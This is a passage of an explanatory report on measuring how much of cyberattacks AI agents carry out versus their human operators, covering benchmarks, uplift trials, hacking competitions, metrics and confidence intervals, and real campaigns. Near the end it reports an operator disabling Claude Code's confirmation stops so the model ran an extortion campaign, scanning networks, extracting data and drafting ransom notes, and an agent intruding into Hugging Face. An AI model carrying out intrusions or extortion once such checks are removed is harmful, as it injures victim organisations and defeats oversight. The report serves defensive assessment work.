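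Both measures are easy to calculate if the assessor publishes how far each run got. Progress is harder to measure on a range like Zero Energy, which has no planted route and so no fixed list of steps to count. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero therefore doesn't show how close it came, and AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

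## Tests in which people and AI share the work

An agent that stalls alone may finish with a little human help, and a person who can't break into a network alone may manage it with an agent. Testers can measure what the person adds by comparing a helped agent with the same agent working alone. They can measure what the AI adds, called uplift, by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. Few studies do both, so when people and AI do well together, it is often unclear which of them was responsible.

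### AutoPenBench: a person hands out the sub-tasks

*AUTOPENBENCH* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of an agent with and without human help. Of its 33 capture-the-flag challenges, 22 are teaching exercises and 11 contain real, publicly known weaknesses from 2014 to 2024. Both versions of the agent ran on GPT-4o.

| Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with a person's help |
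|---|---|---|
| 22 teaching exercises | 27% | 59% |
| 11 real weaknesses | 9% | 73% |
| All 33 | 21% | 64% |

The agent did all the attacking. The person split the goal into sub-tasks and gave these to the agent one at a time. The agent worked on each sub-task by itself until it judged the sub-task finished or ran out of steps, and then wrote a report. The person read the report and wrote the next instruction. In the paper's example, the person first asks the agent to find the target on the network. Later they tell it to keep looking for a weak setting, and at one point they tell it that it has made a mistake and does not yet have full control of the machine. In an intervention log, these messages would count as goals, hints and corrections.

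In the 11 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, the agent working alone always found the target machine. But it identified the vulnerable application in only 55 percent of the tasks, because it tended to rely on its first scan and not look further. It then chose the right attack in 83 percent of the tasks where it had identified the application. This left it ready to break in on about five of the 11 tasks, and it solved one. With a person's help, it reached that point in all 11 tasks and solved eight.

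Help with the break-in itself may have mattered more than help with reconnaissance, although the improvement in reconnaissance is easier to see. Alone, the agent found the right attack in five of the 11 tasks and finished one of those five, or 20 percent. If the person had helped only with finding the attack, the agent would have been ready to break in on all 11 tasks but would still have finished only about 20 percent of them. If the person had helped only with the break-in, about 33 percent of the tasks would have been finished (0.45 × 0.73). These estimates rest on very few tasks and assume that the hand-off changes nothing, but in both cases one kind of help alone falls far short of the 73 percent reached with both.

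The person's help may not explain the whole gain. Between sub-tasks, the software erased the helped agent's working memory except for its latest report, while the unhelped agent kept its full history. Gioacchini and colleagues think the erasure helped because it left the agent with less irrelevant text to read. A third set of runs could have separated the two effects by erasing the memory in the same way but taking the sub-tasks from a fixed list written in advance. The person's live judgment could be credited with part of the gain only if the helped agent did better than the agent in those runs.

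Gioacchini and colleagues did not compare helpers with different levels of skill, so their test doesn't show whether this kind of collaboration needs little knowledge of security, as they hoped. It also doesn't show the most that a person and GPT-4o could have achieved together. In some of the 12 tasks that the agent failed even with help, it kept repeating an unsuitable attack, and an expert allowed to take over the keyboard might have finished those tasks.

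### RAND's trial and its rerun

RAND's randomized trial for AISI, which Aguirre and colleagues ran between September 2025 and January 2026, measured the uplift instead. The 157 participants had eight hours to work on challenges that involved working in networks, taking control of operating systems, and finding and exploiting weaknesses. Those in the AI group could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as chatbots. They had to decide what to ask, judge the answers, and carry out the attack themselves.

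AI may have had an effect even though most of the trial's results were not statistically significant. For example, if each group had 40 novices, and 40 percent finished the easiest attack chain with AI and 22 percent without, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 38 points. (These numbers are invented to match the 18-point uplift that the trial found on that chain.) A trial of this size could easily miss an effect that would matter a good deal to defenders. On the harder chains, hardly anyone in either group succeeded, so there was little to compare.

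Aguirre and colleagues call the novices' gains on the early questions "onboarding" uplift. They think the AI gave the novices some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. A log of who carried out each step would barely show this help, since the novices still did the steps themselves.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times faster than novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times faster than those without it. These differences were not significant either. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would make the measured speed gain smaller than the true one.

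Sperisen and colleagues also gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the model usage cost less than $20 in total. The person had done nearly everything in the trial but now only cleared hung processes, and the success rate on the harder challenges rose from nearly zero to 100%.

RAND tested only two of the four combinations needed to show whether the new division of labor caused this change.

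| | Person attacks with a chatbot | Agent attacks by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2025 | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | Not tested |
| Models from 2026 | Not tested | Solved every challenge |

Several things changed at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The 2026 models knew more and planned better. Claude Code could run commands and read the results directly, while a participant with a chatbot had to carry text back and forth. Of the participants who met a refusal, 40 percent needed three or more follow-ups, whereas the agent finished every challenge, so refusals cannot have stopped it. Researchers who had run the trial also took the place of recruited participants, and they knew that every challenge had a solution and how to install and run the agent.

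The rerun shows that these challenges no longer require human skill in any phase they cover. That holds whatever caused the improvement, and it may be the more important finding for a defender. An assessor can't determine from the two studies how much a participant in 2025 would have gained by handing the whole task to an agent, or how well a novice would do with a 2026 chatbot. The studies also provide little evidence about defended networks, because nobody was watching for intruders in the challenges.

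### The same models as chatbot and as agent

A university competition comes closer to filling the missing cell for 2025. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour capture-the-flag event with 17 new challenges, worth 7,700 points in total. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and received a chat assistant with three Claude models. The researchers also ran agents on the same challenges with the same models, so the two arrangements no longer differed in model.

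The best agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $95. The way people used the chat assistant, as recorded in its logs, may explain why most teams did worse. People most often pasted in a whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. When it suggested a command, they usually ran it and pasted back the output, with a median delay of 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1 percent of the suggested commands. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these users were essentially acting as an interface between the AI and the computer.

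The allocation table would list "person" under acting, and perhaps under deciding. In practice, the person mainly relayed information slowly, and little was lost by handing that work to an agent. Refusals followed a similar pattern, with 91 percent of those in the chat logs going to people who had little experience of using AI. The agents did not have the same trouble. Some of the gap between RAND's two studies therefore probably comes from moving work from people to agents, and not only from better models.

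The 41 competitors in the study were not experts, and an agent that beats a beginner with a chatbot might not beat an expert with the same chatbot. Of the competitors, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a competition. Those with more AI experience succeeded in 62 percent of their tasks with the assistant, compared with 27 percent for those with little.

The agent's scaffold mattered just as much. Sonnet 4.5 solved 12 of the 17 challenges in the best of four scaffolds but only three in the worst. The better scaffolds let the model run any command and install what it needed, while the weaker ones restricted it to fixed tools. Claude Haiku 3.5, the least capable model, solved no more than three challenges in any scaffold. An assessor who replaces a person with an agent therefore also chooses a scaffold, and a poor choice can hide the agent's whole benefit.

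### Hack The Box: teams that chose their own group

Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, made a much larger comparison through NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition it held in November 2025. Of the teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges, 120 had AI agents and 958 were human-only. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* puts the AI teams' solve rate at 3.2 times as high as the human-only teams', but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5 percent of each group.

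Hack The Box calculated the 3.2 by taking a ratio for each challenge and averaging the ratios. This gives great weight to challenges that few human teams solved, so the 3.2 doesn't mean that the average AI team solved 3.2 times as many challenges as the average human team. Suppose that 40 percent of AI teams and 20 percent of human teams solve an easy challenge, and that 4 percent and 0.5 percent solve a hard one. The ratios are 2 and 8, which average 5, but the average AI team solves only 2.1 times as many challenges as the average human team.

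Only 441 of the 958 human teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 87 of the 120 AI teams. Among the teams that did, AI teams solved 27 percent of the challenges and human teams 16 percent, a ratio of 1.7. This lower ratio is probably more useful because it leaves out people who looked at a challenge or two and then left.

The main problem is that teams chose their own group, which no recalculation can fix. The AI competition was a separate event with $50,000 in AI credits as prizes, and a team needed an agent that could connect to the competition's software. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes how the fifth-place entrant adapted an agent they already had for such challenges and spread the work over six machines. Someone able to do that may well have beaten the average human team without any AI. The bias could also favor the human teams if the best human hackers preferred to compete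 by hand, and nobody knows how large either effect is.

Comparing the top 5 percent of each group still compares people who chose AI with people who did not, and it leaves only six AI teams against 48 human teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, which Hack The Box takes as a sign that people still lead on the hardest problems. But there were eight times as many human teams, so even if both groups had exactly the same spread of ability, the best team overall would come from the human group 89 percent of the time (958 ÷ 1,078). Better evidence for a human lead is that all 120 AI teams failed on the same three challenges and that, according to 0ca, the top human team solved all three.

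Sources differ on whether AI teams were faster than human teams overall. Hack The Box reports that, among teams that solved something, AI teams were 43 percent faster by median time. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average. A few very slow teams could raise an average without changing a median, but neither source explains the difference. Both report that the best AI teams were three to four times faster than the best human teams.

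The label "AI team" also covers several divisions of labor. 0ca mostly started agents, watched for them to stop, and encouraged them to try another approach when they gave up, but worked more interactively with an agent on five challenges. 0ca describes the entry as free of manual intervention, meaning that no person solved a challenge by hand. But telling an agent to try again can change a run, so an assessor would have to log it. Without such logs from all 120 teams, the competition compares people who used AI in some way with people who did not, and it can't show what the agents would have done alone.

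In Hack The Box's 2026 competition for company teams, agents were most common among the strongest teams. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counted them in 17 of the top 25 teams, and cautions that this does not prove that the agents caused the better results. Agent accounts submitted 4.2 percent of the correct answers, but this figure leaves out answers that an agent found and a person submitted. Competition rules can encourage people to submit agents' answers themselves. In a competition mode that combines people and AI, Hack The Box rewards "human expertise augmented with AI, not unattended AI execution", and may withhold prizes from teams that automate too much.

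The organizers could remove the selection problem without forcing anybody into a group. For each team, they could randomly choose 18 of the 36 challenges on which to allow agents and forbid them on the other 18. They could then compare each team's results with agents to its own results without them, and a strong team's skill would raise both.

### When human help adds to an agent's results, and when it takes away

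A helper can rescue a run that would have failed, but can also spoil one that would have succeeded, for example by refusing a good proposal or by taking so long to answer that the time runs out. The result depends on both:

success with help = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × r

Here a is the agent's success rate when it works alone, s is the fraction of its successes that the person spoils, and r is the fraction of its failures that the person rescues. In AutoPenBench, the agent failed 26 tasks when working alone. Assuming the person spoiled none of the agent's successes, they rescued 14 of these failures, or 54 percent. The assumption is reasonable because the agent, when helped, still solved all six teaching exercises it had solved alone.

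Suppose a helper always rescues 54 percent of failures but also spoils 5 percent of successes. (The 5 percent is invented.)

| Agent alone | Agent with this helper |
|---|---|
| 21% | 63% |
| 60% | 79% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 98% | 94% |

The same helper triples the success rate of a weak agent and lowers that of a strong one. It makes no net difference to an agent that already succeeds about 92 percent of the time. In practice the break-even rate may be lower, because the few tasks a strong agent still fails are likely to be hard for the helper too.

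Tang and colleagues found clear cases in which people misdirected the AI. Competitors who knew little about the subject gave it too little context, then kept working with it on an idea that could not succeed. Some gave it the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. This worked 13 percent of the time, about half the overall success rate of inexperienced AI users. Something similar seems to have happened at NeuroGrid. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the weaker AI teams were 12.5 percent slower than comparable human teams and often got trapped in unproductive loops. Hack The Box linked this to limited oversight and limited skill with the tools. But the agents may have gone wrong by themselves without people noticing, in which case the result would reflect a low rescue rate rather than harm done by the helper.

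People add most when they know or can do something that the agent can't. In a follow-up, Tang and colleagues asked the developers of the best agent to return to the five challenges it had failed and help it where necessary. Together, they and the agent solved two more, which raised the score from 4,900 to 5,700 points, enough to have won the competition. On one of the two, the agent had used up its budget trying to start a program that needed a screen, which its computer didn't have. A person told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested that it read more of the code, while the agent did the rest of the work.

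Tang and colleagues conclude from this that agents work best on such challenges with a person in the loop, but the evidence is thin. The agent had already had up to three attempts at each challenge, but it got no extra attempt without help for comparison, and it might have solved one of the five on another try. The helpers had also built the agent, so they knew its weaknesses better than most operators would. Two of the obstacles came from the test set-up, and the same model would have needed less help if an assessor had given it a screen and the missing file at the start.

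The follow-up does show a sensible way to arrange help, because the person entered only after the agent had failed and so could not spoil a success. A helper who comments on every move has many more chances to make the agent fail. To test for this, the assessor can randomly assign runs to go with or without such a helper from the start, and compare success rates on tasks that the agent usually solves alone.

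On many existing tests, success rates can no longer show what a person adds to the strongest agents. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's Astra models beat AISI's hardest range alone. When an agent already succeeds, a person can improve the run only in other ways, such as by saving time or avoiding alarms. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders, who can detect an attack and respond. An experienced operator might make a difference there by telling the agent when to wait or which machine to leave alone. Neither of the RAND studies nor either of the competitions tested this.

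## Calculating the AI's share of an operation

An intervention log and a list of scored steps are enough to calculate how much of an operation AI carried out. An assessor can choose from at least seven measures, which can give very different results for the same operation.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Share of steps | Steps done by AI ÷ all steps |
| Share of expert hours | Hours an expert would need for the AI's steps ÷ hours an expert would need for all steps |
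| Human share of working time | Human working time ÷ (human working time + AI working time) |
| Interventions per hour | Number of interventions ÷ length of the run in hours |
| Longest stretch without help | Longest time between one intervention and the next |
| Share of decisions | Decisions made by AI ÷ all decisions |
| Success alone over success with help | Agent's success rate alone ÷ its success rate with a person's help |

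### Steps and expert hours

The share of steps is the easiest to calculate, because most ranges score the steps anyway. In the best early run on The Last Ones, from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, it comes to

22 ÷ 32 = 69%

This measure gives every step the same weight. AISI's estimates of expert time, 6 hours for those 22 steps and 14 for the whole attack, give a much lower share of expert hours:

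6 ÷ 14 = 43%

On average, an expert would need about 16 minutes for each step the agent completed and 48 minutes for each of the other ten. A range's designers can also change the share of steps completed without changing the attack. If AISI had divided each of the last ten steps into three, the same run would have scored 22 of 52, or 42 percent.

Both percentages come from an unfinished attack. Nobody did the remaining ten steps, so the agent did all the work in that run. The 69 and 43 percent would be AI shares only if a person finished the attack without redoing any of the agent's work.

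Weighting by expert hours is also flawed, because the hours are estimates. AISI later raised its estimate for the whole range by six hours, to 20. The effect on the 43 percent figure depends on which steps account for the increase.

| Where the extra six hours belong | Expert hours for the agent's 22 steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All in the ten steps it did not complete | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Spread over all steps in proportion | 8.6 of 20 | 43% |
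| All in the 22 steps it completed | 12 of 20 | 60% |

If the estimators were wrong by the same factor everywhere, the AI's share would be unaffected, because the error would cancel from the numerator and denominator. But the estimates are probably least reliable for the longest work, and an uneven error would distort the share. In its separate collection of shorter tasks, AISI timed human experts on just over a third and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks in that collection take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. AISI also notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. Expert hours therefore measure how much skilled labor the AI replaced, which may differ from how hard the work was for the AI.

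An assessor can also weight steps by difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system in which the designers of a simulated attack score each step before any AI attempts it, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. They rate the step on capabilities such as reconnaissance and staying hidden, with written descriptions of what each rating means. Each additional point stands for a roughly exponential increase in difficulty, so the scores s₁ to sₙ of n steps combine as

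combined difficulty = ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

The designers then add one score for planning the whole operation, divided by five.

Irregular's example is a ten-step exercise modeled on APT29, a group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The two hardest steps score 3.4 and 3.0, and the total is 5.4, of which planning contributes about 0.8. Working backward through the formula shows that those two steps account for about half of the sum inside the logarithm. An agent that completed the other eight would have done 80 percent of the steps but only about half of the work when weighted by difficulty.

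Irregular does not calculate such a share. It publishes the score for each step beside the total, because two attacks with the same total can be hard at different steps. Any share based on steps would also miss planning, which Irregular scores separately. Planning runs through the whole operation and belongs to no single step, so a person could do all of it without being counted.

### Working time

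Robotics researchers have long compared how much time a person and a machine spend on a task. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the person's share "robot attention demand":

attention demand = interaction effort ÷ (interaction effort + neglect time)

Interaction effort is roughly the time a person spends dealing with the robot. Neglect time is how long the robot then works acceptably without attention. For an intrusion, interaction effort is the operator's working time and neglect time is the agent's.

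The two examples Anthropic published from GTG-1002's espionage campaign include the times needed to calculate the human share. Those times are ranges, so the share is also a range.

| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Lowest human share | Highest human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scanning to the first moves inside a network | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 2 ÷ 242 = 1% | 10 ÷ 70 = 14% |
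| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 5 ÷ 365 = 1% | 20 ÷ 140 = 14% |

The lowest human shares come from combining the longest run with the shortest review, and the highest from combining the shortest run with the longest review. If longer runs also needed longer reviews, the human share would be between 3 and 5 percent. People did between about 1 and 14 percent of the work by time, and they also controlled all three approvals that Anthropic names.

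The AI share by this measure is between 86 and 99 percent, which overlaps with Anthropic's published range of 80 to 90 percent. The overlap is poor confirmation because Anthropic's figure is a share of "tactical work" across the whole campaign, while this one is a share of working time in two examples.

The formula also adds hours of human work to hours of agent running time, which aren't comparable. The amount of work a person does in an hour is fairly stable, at least among people of similar skill, but the amount an agent does can vary widely with the model and hardware. Suppose an operator spends ten minutes reviewing a piece of work. The human share is 14 percent if the agent took one hour to do the work and 4 percent if it took four, so the slower agent looks more autonomous. Olsen and Goodrich noticed this problem with robots, which a person can leave alone for longer if they move more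 slowly.

Running several agents at once causes a similar confusion. Four agents that each work for an hour side by side use four hours of AI time but one hour of clock time. Ten minutes of human review is 4 percent of the total if you count AI time and 14 percent if you count clock time. Claude worked on several of GTG-1002's targets in parallel, so anyone calculating a share for the whole campaign would have to choose which time to count.

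Converting the agent's work into expert hours puts it in the same unit as the people's work. If an expert would have needed 16 hours for what the agent did, ten minutes of expert review is about 1 percent of the total, however long the agent ran. The conversion can also leave out wasted work. If Claude spends an hour trying a password it invented, that hour counts toward the AI's working time but adds no expert hours, because an expert would not have needed to do it. However, the assessor again depends on somebody's estimate of the expert hours.

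The human side is hard to measure for a different reason, which is that much of an operator's effort is thought. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an observer can't tell whether a person is concentrating on a robot or daydreaming. They suggest giving the person a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and measuring how much of it they complete. If an operator solves 100 problems an hour when doing only arithmetic and 80 while supervising an agent, supervision takes up about a fifth of her attention. The method would not suit every test, since the arithmetic may make her a worse supervisor.

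Set-up work can change the result more than any of this. Olsen and Goodrich remark that a robot may run by itself for long periods only because its designers keep spending far longer on rebuilding and reprogramming it. Suppose that GTG-1002's members spent 200 hours, an invented figure, building their scaffold and used it against 30 targets, or 6.7 hours per target. If Claude worked for four hours on each target and the operator for ten minutes, the human share would be 4 percent without the set-up work and 63 percent with it. Both figures are valid, but the first describes the labor needed for the next attack and the second describes the labor spent on the whole campaign.

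### Interventions per hour and the longest stretch without help

Interventions per hour and the longest stretch without help don't measure the AI's share of an operation, though people often quote them as evidence of autonomy. In the invented log of the attack on the freight company, the operator intervened nine times, or 1.8 times per hour if the run lasted five hours.

This rate treats a one-minute restart the same as a six-minute hint, and it makes slow agents look less dependent on people. Suppose an operator had approved three moves in each of the median Zero Energy runs, which took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rates would be 0.07 and 0.19 interventions per hour, so the faster model would seem almost three times as dependent on people. Counting interventions per completed attack would give three for both models.

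In the freight company log, the longest stretch without any intervention is 42 minutes, between the correction at 3:57 and the final approval at 4:40. If the assessor counts only interventions that changed the agent's course, the longest stretch is 2 hours and 18 minutes, from the start of the run to the hint about the backup server. Someone who wants to advertise the agent's independence will prefer the second figure, so assessors should state in their reports what they counted as help.

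The measure also depends on the operator. Olsen and Goodrich found that users often stepped in before the robot had noticed any problem, for example when it was heading into a dead end. They add that a user who doesn't trust a robot will step in much sooner. The longest stretch in a log shows how long the operator left the agent alone, which may be much shorter than the time the agent could have worked unaided.

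Anthropic measured something close to this in ordinary use of Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because a more capable model may finish the same work faster and several agents working in parallel also shorten the turn. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests to Anthropic that users' growing trust and ambition were part of the cause.

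Such times are easy to confuse with expert hours, which measure how long a task would take a person. Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, a research nonprofit, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 45 minutes, by contrast, is how long Claude actually worked.

Another weakness of the longest stretch is that, as a maximum, it tends to grow as the assessor adds runs, even if the agent stays the same. The median stretch, or a fixed percentile like Anthropic's, does not have this tendency.

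### Decisions

Decisions are the hardest to count, because an agent that issues a command has also decided to issue it. Anthropic studied who decides what in Claude Code by having an AI model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to Claude or the user. By this count, people made about 70 percent of planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, and what counts as finished) and about 20 percent of execution decisions (matters such as which files to change and which commands to run).

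Merging the planning and execution percentages into one figure would hide most of the information, because the result also depends on how many decisions of each kind a session contains. If people make 70 percent of planning decisions and 20 percent of execution decisions, they make 15 of the 50 decisions (30 percent) in a session with 10 planning and 40 execution decisions. In a session with 40 planning and 10 execution decisions, they make 30 of the 50 (60 percent), even though the division of labor is the same.

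GTG-1002 is a more extreme case. If the assessor counts only the three named approvals, the AI's share of decisions is zero. If she also counts each time Claude chose which system to examine or which login details to try, its share is probably well over 90 percent. Weighting the decisions by importance would help in principle, but there is no agreed way to decide how many choices of password equal one choice of victim. A list of the important decisions and who made each one is more useful than a percentage.

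The person's contribution can also be important when the AI does a lot. In the same study, a typical prompt from a novice led Claude to take about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. Anthropic also found that expert sessions succeeded more often. A count of actions would give the AI a larger share in the experts' sessions, even though those users contributed more knowledge.

### Success alone over success with help

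The last measure uses results instead of a log. For AutoPenBench, where Gioacchini and colleagues found success rates of 21 percent alone and 64 percent with help, it is

21 ÷ 64 = 0.33

The agent solved about one task alone for every three it solved with help. This ratio measures how much success depended on the person. It does not mean that AI did a third of the work, because the agent carried out all the attacking in both conditions. Its share of the steps in the helped runs would be close to 100 percent.

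The ratio also varies with the tasks. It is 6 ÷ 13, or 46 percent, on the teaching exercises and 1 ÷ 8, or 13 percent, on the real weaknesses. A test with a higher proportion of teaching exercises would have made the same agent look more independent.

A more basic flaw is that the ratio depends on who helps. If a poor helper had raised the success rate only from 21 to 25 percent, the ratio would be 84 percent, and the agent would seem to need little help. The ratio exceeds 100 percent when help lowers the success rate. It is 104 percent for the hypothetical agent that succeeded 98 percent of the time alone and 94 percent with a helper. The assessor should therefore publish both success rates and say how skilled the helper was.

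An analyst can't calculate this ratio for a single real attack, because the attack happens only once, with whatever help the operators gave. Calculating it requires a test that runs the same tasks with and without that help.

### Uncertainty in small samples

All of these figures come from a limited number of runs. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but another ten might have produced one success or five. A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range of success rates that are compatible with the result. The textbook formula, with p for the observed success rate and n for the number of runs, is

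p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The textbook interval works badly in small tests. If an agent fails all ten runs, p is 0 and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the agent could never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated 80,000 small tests with known success rates. Even with 100 questions per test, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time instead of 95.

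They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chose the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results, after comparing several methods on simulated and real data. The choice hardly matters in large samples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a Wilson interval of 83.8 to 91.2 percent for 264 successes in 300 cases, about half a percentage point lower at each end than the textbook interval. Tests of whole intrusions rarely have close to 300 runs, so the choice can matter more for them.

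| Result | Successful runs | 95 percent Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| A later version of the same model | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |
| An invented agent that never succeeds | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |

The first two intervals overlap a good deal. Overlap alone doesn't settle whether two results differ, but a direct comparison also gives little evidence of a difference. Fisher's exact test shows that if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally able, a gap of at least three successes would still appear about 37 percent of the time. The last row matters for anyone who wants to report that an agent "cannot" do something, since an agent that succeeds one time in four could still fail ten times in a row.

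Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either side takes nearly 100 runs when the success rate is around 50 percent. This would cost about $8,500 at AISI's figure of roughly $85 for a run of The Last Ones with Opus 4.6. A government institute can afford that when the agent works alone, but doing so many runs is much less practical when an expert has to be present for every one.

Counting steps instead of runs does not solve the problem. Mythos Preview completed about 220 of the 320 possible steps in its ten runs, or 69 percent. Steps in the same run depend on one another, because an agent that stops at step 18 also misses the 14 after it. Treating the 320 steps as separate trials therefore gives an interval that is too narrow, 64 to 74 percent. With three complete runs and an average of about 18 steps in the other seven, an interval based on the ten run totals is at least as wide as 53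 to 84 percent. Even that interval is only a rough guide, because Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for grouped data also fails in small samples.

The AutoPenBench ratio is similarly uncertain. If the helped agent solved every task that the unhelped agent did, the ratio is 7 of 21 tasks, with an interval of about 17 to 55 percent.

Some official reports already show intervals. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of a Chinese model, puts 95 percent error bars on its success rates for writing exploits. The shaded bands in AISI's graphs of The Last Ones instead span the worst run to the best, so they tend to widen as AISI adds runs, whereas a confidence interval narrows.

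A confidence interval covers only random variation between runs, not errors in the expert hours. More runs wouldn't show whether the best early agent did 30 or 60 percent of the work on The Last Ones. The interval also applies only to the network tested. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes were all on Zero Energy, so they can't show how often it would succeed on a different network.

### What a report should contain

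No single measure is good enough to stand alone, but a short set covers most of what a reader needs:

- The starting point, the phases tested, and whether anyone was defending the network.
- The number of runs and of complete successes, with a 95 percent interval. If the report describes the best run, it should give the average as well.
- The steps done by AI, by people and by nobody, with the expert hours for each and how the assessor estimated them.
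- The minutes people spent during the run, by kind of intervention, and separately the hours they spent on set-up.
- The agent's running time and the number of agents working at once.
- Each important decision and who made it.
- The agent's success rates with and without help, if people helped in the test, and the helper's level of skill.

AISI's best early result on The Last Ones could then read: "The agent started inside an undefended simulated network and worked without help. In the best run by any of seven models, it completed 22 of 32 steps, which represent about 6 of the 14 hours we estimated an expert would need for the whole attack. Nobody did the other ten steps. We later raised the 14-hour estimate to 20." A full account would also give that model's average and the hours spent on set-up.

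Most of the list would be blank for GTG-1002, because Anthropic published little of this information beyond the three approvals and the working times in two examples.

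## Estimating the division of labor in real attacks since 2025

Attackers don't give investigators a log of when people intervened, so investigators have to infer what the AI did and what people did from the traces an attack leaves. Each kind of trace covers a different part of the work.

### What each kind of evidence shows

An AI company's investigators can read the operator's requests to the company's model and the commands the model issued. They can't see what the operator did by hand or with another company's model, and this limit also applied to GTG-1002.

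A victim can use its own network records to reconstruct what an intruder did. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions after an AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026, according to Outpost24's *Agentic AI Security Risks*. Most of those actions failed. A list like this can show that an intruder worked faster or longer than a person could, but not who chose the victim or what instructions the agent had. It also leaves out any attempts the same agent made on other companies, including failed ones.

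A server the attacker used may hold code, settings, lists of targets and stolen files. Investigators obtain one when the authorities seize it or, as in most recent cases, when the attacker leaves it open to the internet by mistake. The code shows which actions the system could take without a person's approval, but not whether the operator was watching during the attack or what they did on another machine.

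The best evidence is usually the session logs that agents leave on the computer where they run. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a large collection of these logs from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes them as one of the clearest views yet of how criminals use AI. The logs are close to an intervention log because they contain the operator's instructions, in order, for every model used on that machine, but they omit anything the operator did without an agent.

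Two kinds of evidence sometimes cover the same campaign. In August 2026, attackers exploited flaws in the print management software PaperCut. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* reports that the security company GreyNoise found an attacker who had used AI to develop and test attacks in a private lab and then deployed hundreds of agents. The attacker went from an empty workspace to a successful attack on a real system in less than four hours. Another company, Blackpoint, recovered files from a directory the same attacker had left exposed, which showed more about how the attacker worked with AI. According to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), the attacker also used AI to compile the lists of targets, a job that people did in GTG-1002's campaign.

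Most cases have only one observer. For example, Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* notes that only Dream Security had published an analysis of the files behind a 2026 campaign against Taiwan, and that no other company had confirmed a link to a particular Chinese state body.

### The data-extortion case of 2025

Three months before it published the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic described a criminal it calls GTG-2002. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), this person used Claude Code against at least 17 organizations within a month, including healthcare providers and government bodies, and threatened to publish the victims' data unless they paid.

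Much of the human contribution was a file of standing instructions that set out the operator's preferred methods and how to prioritize targets. In a simulated session summary that Anthropic published to illustrate the case, the operator supplies the details for getting into the network and has turned off the confirmations at which Claude would otherwise have stopped. If the real sessions were similar, a person did part of the work of gaining initial access and then let Claude continue without asking for approval.

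Claude scanned thousands of possible entry points, worked inside the networks, and extracted and sorted the data. It also studied the victims' finances, suggested how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. These last three tasks don't fit into any of the five phases, and an assessor who stopped counting at data removal would miss them.

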